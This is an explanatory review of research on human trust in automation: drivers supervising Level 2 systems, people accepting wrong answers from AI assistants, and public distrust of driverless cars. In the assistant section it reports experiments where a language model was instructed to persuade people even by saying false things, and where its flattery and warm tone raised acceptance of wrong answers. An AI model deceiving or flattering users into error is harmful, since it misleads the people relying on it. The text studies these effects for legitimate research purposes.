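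In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could handle the whole drive but asked them to supervise it, without touching the wheel. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, and only one driver steered before it braked. During the half hour, 11 of the 30 took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One looked away for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Their trust was well calibrated to what they knew, because they had just heard that the car was designed to drive itself for the entire route, and it did.

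The other two experiments were a fairer test. The researchers told the 76 drivers that the car had limitations and that they must step in when needed, and the car neither braked for the object nor warned them about it. Reminders appeared when a driver looked away for too long, and they worked in that nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. Allowing for chance, the true share could be about 19% to 39%.

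More instruction hardly reduced crashes. Five of the 16 drivers who read a two-page manual crashed, as did 16 of the 60 who attended a class about a week earlier, with videos of the situations in which they would have to act. The 16 with the manual had even seen the car drift into the next lane a quarter of an hour before the obstacle, and six of them let it drift. One of the drivers who went on to hit the bag was about to steer, but expected the car to do so first.

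In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the video of the same 76 drivers. Thirty of them had been told to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation crashed. They had seen the object, but 95% of them said they had expected the car to act, despite the warnings.

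This is the best evidence that watching the road is different from supervising a car, but it has several weaknesses. The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a rubbish bag without braking has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car. They also worked for a carmaker known for safety and were taking part in its own test, with two staff members on board. Some who crashed in the second experiment said it probably wouldn't have been dangerous to hit the object, and two of the five had decided not to act. The robot study had the same problem. None of the experiments included a group driving by hand, so we can't tell how many of those drivers would have hit an object that appeared three seconds ahead of them.

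The drivers who crashed were looking at the object when they hit it, but many had not been watching closely enough beforehand to notice what the car could and couldn't do. Pipkorn and colleagues mention a further analysis in which 70% of these drivers had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared hands-free Level 2 driving with manual driving in a simulator. Drivers generally looked at hazards about as soon with the automation on as with it off, but they braked or steered significantly later with it on, and had less time left before a collision when they did. When driving manually, most of them acted in anticipation of the hazard.

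Leaving a sudden event to the car isn't always wrong. In *Do you trust me?*, people spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself, and then the car swerved around a sudden hazard. Most of them didn't intervene, and they were right not to, because the car was already avoiding the hazard and a driver who grabs the wheel mid-swerve could make things worse. But drivers can't tell whether the car is about to swerve until it is too late to take over, and someone who has seen it handle everything for hours will assume that it is.

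### What drivers do over a month

Researchers may learn little about everyday users of a system from half an hour on a test track. IIHS has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to follow drivers for about a month at a time in cars fitted with cameras.

In the earliest of these studies, drivers who were new to Volvo's Pilot Assist at first behaved much as they did without it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The effect was larger than with adaptive cruise control alone, which adjusts the car's speed but leaves the steering to the driver. This fits the idea that people use the time automation frees up to do other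 things.

In a later study, 29 volunteers drove Volvos with Pilot Assist and were distracted about 30% of the time while using it, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were much more likely to check a phone, eat or do something else with their hands and eyes while using it than when they drove unassisted. Some grew more distracted as the weeks passed, and others were distracted from the beginning. The theory of complacency doesn't easily explain the second group, because people who start texting on the first day haven't learned from experience that the system is reliable. They may have assumed it was, or switched it on in order to text.

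It is hard to say how much distraction the system causes, because drivers may mostly use it on easy stretches of road, where they might have looked at a phone anyway. To separate the system's effect from the road's, researchers would have to switch the system on and off at random, or compare the same driver on the same stretch of road with and without it. The increase in distraction among some drivers during the month is better evidence that the system contributes, since their roads probably didn't get easier in that time.

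The third study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. The warnings are not a reliable measure of inattention because they depended on force on the steering wheel. A driver who was watching the road with relaxed hands could set one off, while a driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel might not.

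The drivers usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds, which stopped the warning from escalating. They got quicker with practice, and many mastered the timing of the reminders. IIHS interprets the faster responses as a sign that drivers had learned how long they could safely ignore the car. That explanation is more plausible than better supervision, because the drivers used the gaps between reminders for other activities. IIHS president David Harkey compared the process to training and said that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do". The study covered only 14 people, all new to the technology and driving one model of car, so it can't show how common the habit is among owners.

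### What the name suggests

Drivers form expectations of a system before they use it, partly from its name. In a 2019 survey, IIHS gave more than 2,000 American drivers only the names of several driver-assistance systems and asked what they thought was safe to do while using each one. For "Autopilot", 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist".

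The word may not fully explain these answers, because many respondents had surely heard of Tesla and seen videos of people riding with their hands in their laps. A 2020 study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, avoided this problem by using invented names. Some participants learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" and others about one called "DriveAssist", but both were really General Motors' Super Cruise. In the first group, 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the second.

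Even this study doesn't isolate the effect of a name on expectations, because the "AutonoDrive" group also had an introduction that emphasized what the system could do, while the "DriveAssist" group heard more about its limits. Together, the two studies make it likely that a system's name shifts what people believe about it at first. They don't show whether the effect lasts after a month of driving with the system, or whether it causes crashes.

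### When nobody is watching

The best-known crash involving a supervisor who wasn't watching happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An SUV that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The SUV was a prototype driverless taxi, but the employee in the driver's seat had the same task as a Level 2 driver. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that the employee was distracted by a television programme on her phone.

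According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, in part because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee looked down for most of that time and looked up about one second before the car hit her. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

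The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for not assessing the risks adequately and having no effective way to deal with complacency in its operators. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It recorded video of its operators but rarely reviewed it, so an operator who stopped watching the road got no feedback from the car or her employer.

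The board blamed this crash on both the employee's conduct and her working conditions. Her only job was to supervise the car, and she was doing something no careful driver would do. But Uber had her work in conditions where attention is known to fail: a long, monotonous shift, a system that usually worked, and nobody checking on her.

Crashes of ordinary cars using Autopilot show the same failure on a larger scale. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or lessen the crash. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In 59 of the crashes the agency examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered very late or not at all. The agency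 blamed the combination of weak checks on drivers' attention and too few limits on their use of Autopilot.

Ten seconds is long enough to notice a parked fire engine, so these drivers were almost certainly either not watching, or watching and waiting for the car to act, like the drivers on the Swedish test track. But the analysis can't show how common inattention is, because it covers only crashes. Suppose drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, and miss half of all hazards when inattentive and 1% when attentive. Out of every 1,000 hazards, they would miss 50 while inattentive and 9 while attentive. An inattentive driver would therefore be involved in 85% of the crashes, even though drivers were paying attention 90% of the time.

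### Drivers who keep watching

Researchers have to record ordinary driving to find out how people behave when nothing goes wrong. For *The Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT recorded Tesla owners with cameras in their cars. The owners drove more than 300,000 miles, about 35% of them with Autopilot on. The researchers annotated nearly 9,000 cases in which a driver took over in a difficult situation, and concluded that the owners had stayed alert enough to take over effectively.

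This contradicts the idea that drivers stop caring once they switch the system on. It is also stronger evidence than a survey, because it records what people did. But the owners knew about the cameras. They were also early buyers of an expensive car who had volunteered for a study of it, so they may have been unusually interested in what it could do.

The more serious limitation is how often the cars needed help. The owners met a difficult situation roughly every ten miles, which is several times an hour on a motorway. They got the same kind of frequent feedback that kept participants alert in the 1993 cockpit experiment, where the changing routine was never dependable for long. Their vigilance is good evidence about a system that often needs help, but much weaker evidence about one that goes for months without a dangerous mistake, which is what carmakers are trying to build.

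## Why do people accept wrong answers from AI assistants?

People accept wrong answers from AI assistants mainly because wrong answers read much like right ones and people seldom find out which answers were wrong. In one experiment, 48% of participants gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of because of an assistant that had already been wrong four times in a row. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each question, only 21% did. However, accepting a wrong answer is not always bad judgement, and people also reject many right answers.

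### Missing feedback

Both figures come from four experiments that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, if shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would have a smoother surface than a real ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

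The advisor was usually an OpenAI model. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, even if that meant saying false things. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people it persuaded. Some participants got ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer right after each conversation.

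| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Won over by an advisor always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
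| 4, AI advisor | One the participant felt sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | One the participant felt sure of | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad advisor. When people got feedback, they adapted within four short conversations. In the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with on the first question, but only 35% on the fourth.

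Participants did not adapt enough to the assistant's errors. The 61% in the first row had just watched it get four out of four questions wrong, so on a question with two options their best choice was the answer it argued against. They also rated its reliability low, at an average of 2.5 out of 7. Since they were nearly guessing on that question, about 40% would have switched by chance, but it is hard to justify the rest of the 61% switching.

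The 67% in the third experiment all gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, but their choice is easier to defend. They had learned from feedback that the assistant was right all four times and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, which was a result of how the researchers picked the questions. If a person is right half the time, an assistant is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the assistant will be right in 90% of their disagreements on two-option questions. Accepting its answer is then sensible, even though this will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Feedback improved people's calibration, but it gave them no way to tell that this particular answer was wrong.

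The experiments probably overstate how easily an assistant can mislead people in everyday life. The first three used students at one American university, the fourth used adults recruited online, and nobody was rewarded for correct answers. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and people in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. They also asked participants not to look anything up and instructed the assistant to persuade them. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and may back down when a user objects.

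In another way, it is harder to notice in everyday life that an assistant is unreliable. Users who get feedback quickly notice an assistant that is always wrong, but it takes longer to notice one that is wrong in one answer out of 20 on average. They also have to find out that the answer was wrong. Someone who gets a wrong date for a historical event may never hear the right one, and someone who takes bad career advice may wait years for the result and then blame the job market.

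### Fluency read as competence

People who can't judge the content of an answer tend to judge it by how it sounds. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a one-line message stating the assistant's answer, with no argument. On the final question, where that answer was always wrong, the message persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%. People were therefore more than twice as likely to accept a false answer when it came with an explanation.

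The assistant was much more persuasive when it argued for the truth only if people were already confident of the opposite answer. Combining their experiments, the researchers estimate that the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the person was 90% sure of the opposite answer, but only about 1 point when the person was 50% sure. People are more likely to ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, so this advantage gives them little protection against wrong answers.

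Steyvers and colleagues measured the same weakness with ordinary explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, people rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So these probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that readers didn't get.

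Longer explanations made this slightly worse, if anything. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. One model's had a median of 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did respond to plain statements of doubt, giving much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure", but the standard explanations seldom included such statements.

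Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This finding should be given less weight because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. A participant who assumed the questions were typical would have been too confident without misreading anything. Participants also had reason to choose the model's answer. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of those questions. Participants' low score for telling the models' right answers from wrong ones is the sounder result. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old, but there is no sign in newer models' prose that their errors sound less convincing.

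Fluency is only part of why people follow AI assistants more than they follow each other. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer in 83% of conversations and the human advisor's in 65%, including conversations where the two agreed from the start. The AI's messages were about four times as long, but they also contained more substance. The AI used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisors. Even when arguing for a true answer, the human advisors said something false 35% of the time, compared with about 5% for the AI. The human advisors were other participants, and the researchers often told them to defend an answer they had themselves rejected. The comparison therefore shows that people follow an AI more than an unprepared stranger, but not that they would follow it over a physics teacher.

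*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that lay participants couldn't tell AI-written medical answers from doctors' answers. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. The study measured participants' opinions but not their decisions.

An assistant's confidence can also affect how confident users are in their own judgements. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. In another study in the review, by Fernandes and colleagues, people using an AI on logic problems scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The study shows that people can do better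 with an AI's help and still misjudge how well they did. It doesn't show that the AI caused the error, because people also overrate themselves without AI.

### Warmth and flattery

People may accept a chatbot's answer because its tone is friendly, even though tone is no evidence that the answer is true. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot on the page. It gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Its tone was neutral for half of the participants, while for the others it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. Participants could search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

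When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. For example, if half of participants agreed with the neutral version, about two thirds would agree with the warm one. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, and suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflict. But the estimate for right answers was nearly the same (the odds were 1.9 times as high, compared with 2.1 times for wrong answers) and only just missed significance. This suggests that warmth makes people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together, and participants with the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate.

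Flattery poses a similar problem. Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 of their conversations. When the assistant flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. At that ratio, an assistant that would otherwise persuade 67% of people would persuade 83%. No other tactic in the opening message predicted success. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and an assistant may flatter people who already sound half convinced. They adjusted for how each participant opened the conversation, which helps but can't rule this out. Another reason to doubt the effect of flattery is that GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor on the same questions.

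The claim that assistants flatter people into error so far rests mostly on correlations, and the one randomised test found no effect. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,711 people in Britain who used GPT-4o to research political topics. The researchers told some versions of the model to support whatever the user already believed, and others to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people came to believe, compared with the ordinary model. This doesn't settle the matter, because agreeing with people's politics is not quite the same as praising their questions.

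### Citations read as proof

Many readers treat a citation as a sign that someone has already checked the claim. People in the Northwestern University interviews did this with familiar names such as CNN. The browser records from Yazan and colleagues fit this pattern. Their chatbot gave working links with every answer, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened were ones it had linked to. Most people who checked ran their own search instead. This can be reasonable, because a page that misled the chatbot may well mislead the reader too, and an independent source is a better test. The 1% shows that links seldom lead to checking, but not how many people took them as proof. To measure that, researchers would have to show people the same answers with and without links.

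Cited answers can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions on skin conditions with a model that cited source passages. The researchers didn't tell them in advance that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Checking was also easier than it would be in a busy clinic, because the researchers limited the reading by leaving out every question for which the model cited more than five passages, about 11% of the total.

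### A good record carried over to new topics

Users can only judge an assistant on questions whose answers they already know or soon learn. Those questions tend to be about familiar topics, and models do best on facts that appear often in their training text. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time on common topics and 80% of the time on obscure ones. A cook who tries it on 30 questions about cooking will probably find one error or none, and can fairly conclude that it is reliable on that subject. If the cook then trusts it equally on obscure points of tax law, they will expect about 2 errors in 100 answers and get about 20, because they never tested it on questions like these.

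Experiments by Jones and colleagues show that an assistant's good record strongly affects whether people believe it later. In the first experiment, 96% of people accepted a false answer from an assistant that had argued for it after being right four times. A bad record had much less effect when nobody confirmed it. The second experiment gave no feedback, and it began with four questions that participants felt sure about. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them on those questions, they accepted its answer only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the always-right one, which means many people were resisting its false claims. Yet 89% followed the always-wrong assistant on the next question, which they were unsure of.

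Participants had noticed something, because at the end they estimated that the always-wrong assistant had made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they didn't act on it. Perhaps each disagreement left them sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. That caution is partly justified, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who are wrong that often when they feel sure need outside confirmation before they use their own answers to judge an assistant.

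People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at first, but the assistant persuaded them just as often as it persuaded others. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade. Participants rated their own expertise and most were students, so the results are weak evidence about how professional physicists would respond.

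### The cost of checking

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. Participants were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less.

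It would be harsh to blame the 63, because the study gave people little financial reason to check. It paid £12.50 an hour, plus 10 pence for each correct answer. Even someone who knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and who could always find the truth by searching, would have gained an average of only 5 pence per check, equal to 14 seconds' pay. The 82 people who checked everything therefore needed another reason, such as curiosity or conscientiousness.

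Checking also didn't help much, as participants who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict, so a search often turned up the same wrong answer as the chatbot's. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, in France, while the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. A reader who found both dates would need some legal knowledge to choose between them, and might defend 2000. A search would surely help more on a question with an undisputed answer.

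People who tended to consult other AI tools, including the summaries on search pages, were more accurate than those who didn't. But people were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more AI pages than they usually did. Yazan and colleagues conclude that a second AI can be a useful check, which is plausible. The higher accuracy may also be due to the kind of person who consults a second AI, and two assistants trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

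Having a ready answer may discourage people from checking it. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with or without an AI's help. Those with the AI checked other sources much less and got fewer questions right. This resembles the automation bias that psychologists found in flight simulators, where people followed a computer's advice over instruments that could have shown them it was wrong.

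### When people reject right answers

In medicine, the largest recent experiment with lay people found that they often failed to use good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models, and the others used whatever they normally would, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

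When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models named one in about 69%. After those conversations, fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included one. People without the assigned AI had about 1.8 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that somewhat under half of their answers included one. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do.

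The first drop, from 95% to 69%, happened largely because people left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second drop is more surprising. In at least 34 of every 100 cases, the model named a relevant condition and the participant didn't list one. Participants relied too little on right answers, but not simply because they distrusted the model. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were right. Someone picking from the suggestions at random would have done almost as well. Participants had trouble telling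 right suggestions from wrong ones, so they dropped right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. The study used 2024 models and invented patients, so today's assistants may well do better, particularly if they ask for missing symptoms. But a better model alone would not fix the second drop if it still offered a mix of right and wrong conditions.

Some people reject right answers because they underrate the assistant. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer. They avoided some wrong answers but also rejected right ones, and on balance they were slightly less accurate. Koch cites an experiment by He and colleagues with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. The same person might therefore accept too many of an assistant's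 answers about tax law and too few about a subject they wrongly think they have mastered.

### Assistants compared with web search

On average, people seem to learn as much from an assistant as from a search engine. In their main experiment, Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 1,147 people research topics such as immigration and climate change. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with a set of true and false statements before and after their research. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, to almost the same degree. The AI users finished in about 18 minutes, and the search engine users in about 20.

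This is good evidence against the idea that using an assistant for research generally leaves people misinformed. The study covers only four political topics, all widely discussed, so models have plenty of text about them to learn from, and one of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. But other comparisons support the same conclusion. Yazan and colleagues review several in which people using a chatbot did about as well as people using a search engine, with less effort and more satisfaction.

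The results are consistent with the experiments on wrong answers because the two measure different things. Someone who believes everything an assistant says has an over-reliance of 100%, but if the assistant is right on 95 questions out of 100, they may still end up better informed than by searching. The same person would appear well informed in a study that averages over all the questions and gullible in one limited to the five errors. Jones and colleagues, and Yazan and colleagues, made their assistants wrong far more often than a real one would be. This is the right way to study errors, but it is a poor guide to how often errors do damage.

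In an experiment by Si and colleagues, also in that review, people judged whether claims were true using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. With ChatGPT, they worked faster than with Wikipedia and were about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanation was wrong.

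## Why do people distrust driverless cars that crash less than human drivers?

People distrust driverless cars with good safety records partly because they hear about the cars' crashes but never about the crashes the cars avoid. After a mistake, people also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person, and they want a car they can't control to be much safer than an ordinary driver. Some of the distrust is reasonable, because even Waymo's record shows little about deaths, snowy cities or faults that a whole fleet shares.

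### When people see a machine make mistakes

"Algorithm aversion" is a preference for human judgement over a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model's predictions or a human's. In one, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Beforehand, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some neither.

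The model did better in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in predictions about the students, and nearly twice as large when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model beat the human, and even they were less likely to choose it in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but a human's larger mistakes usually had little effect on their confidence in the human.

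Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked six. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer to the truth. They made a mistake only if they then bet on the human, who did even worse. Similarly, someone who learns that Waymo's cars have hurt people has learned something true, but would be wrong to conclude that human drivers would have hurt fewer.

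Other researchers have found that people prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, advised them that it was 163 pounds, and let them guess again. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice, so someone who went from 183 pounds to 173 had moved halfway. On average, people moved 45% of the way if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, using the same airline task, 88% bet on an algorithm over another participant and 66% bet on it over themselves. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict one of their results, and on average they expected people to be averse to the algorithm.

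The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. In Dietvorst's experiments, too, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or had no clear preference. So people often trust an algorithm at first and stop trusting it after they watch it make mistakes.

These experiments' findings may not apply to driverless cars. Human drivers have 5.6 times Waymo's injury-crash rate, a much larger gap than in the prediction tasks. Dietvorst and colleagues don't know whether people would still reject an algorithm many times more accurate. Their participants also saw all of the model's results, while most people learn about driverless cars from news of their failures.

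People's average dislike of AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal (2025)*, a meta-analysis covering 76,142 participants, estimates it at about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen response to an AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time. Responses were more negative in some areas, including transportation, but the overall aversion has almost disappeared in the most recent studies.

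MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, in which people preferred AI only if they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Driving a taxi requires little personal treatment, so distrust of driverless taxis should come mainly from a belief that they drive worse. That fits the polls, in which most Americans think an average driver is safer. The two meta-analyses disagree about robots, though. People liked robots less than other AI in the first, but more than algorithms in the second.

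### How safe people want the cars to be

People who think they drive unusually well have a reason to reject a car that is only slightly safer than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. They also asked half of the participants how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and only 11% of that half would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver.

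In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans. Some of them must be wrong, since only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from driverless cars.

But people's high ratings of their own driving may not cause their high safety demands. In an experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. This lowered their average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then asked for less safety from a human taxi driver, but about as much as before from a driverless car. Overall, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. The earlier link between self-ratings and demands may partly reflect the survey's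 design, because people answered both questions on similar sliders and some may favour high numbers.

Inflated self-ratings also don't explain why people distrust Waymo in particular. If everyone drove as well as the median respondent in the first survey believed they drove, accidents would fall by 66%. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark, so a typical respondent who believed that figure should expect Waymo to drive better than they do. But most people may never have heard the figure, or may not believe it.

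Liu, Wang and Vincent also report that participants in China and South Korea wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk and recorded how many accepted each one. According to Insurance Journal (2018), they concluded that people would tolerate driverless cars that prevented 75–80% of traffic deaths, but would broadly accept them only if safety improved about a hundredfold, to a level comparable to that of trains and airliners.

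Waymo's injury record meets the tolerable level, though the researchers defined that level in terms of deaths. The stricter level makes some sense, because passengers on a train or plane also have no control over the vehicle and expect its operator to be much safer than a motorist.

### Control and blame

People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on this "betrayal aversion". Participants awarded higher damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. That choice makes sense only if the harm is more than 100 times as bad as a failed dose. Companies that sell driverless cars on their safety may provoke the same reaction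 whenever one of the cars hurts someone.

Passengers' lack of control affects how people judge even crashes that the car did not cause. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* found that people noticed the occupant's lack of control and imagined what might have happened if the occupant had been in control. Many of Waymo's crashes involve a serious error by another driver, so this tendency could hurt its reputation even when its cars do nothing wrong. People can reasonably ask whether a human driver would have avoided the crash, but they should also consider how many other crashes that driver would have caused.

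Legal training doesn't remove the double standard. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found that judges rated the same injuries as more serious when an autonomous vehicle caused them than when a human-driven vehicle did. A judge could have good reasons to hold a manufacturer more responsible than a motorist, but those reasons don't make the injury itself more serious.

### How single crashes move opinion

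Fear of driverless cars rose after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. The American Automobile Association (AAA) polled drivers a few months before the crash and again a few weeks after it. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports the results.

| AAA poll | Too afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
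| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |

The rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%. A ten-point change is too big to be chance in polls of about 1,000 people, and the timing makes the crash a likely cause, though other widely reported incidents may also have contributed. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, so opinion was already unstable before the crash. Even after the crash, fear was lower than at the start of 2017.

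*Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) had already listed overreaction to accidents as one of three obstacles. But some reaction to the Tempe crash was justified. American drivers travel about 90 million miles for every death, and Uber's test cars had covered only a few million. One death over that distance was real evidence that Uber's cars were dangerous, but much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which the AAA's question also covered.

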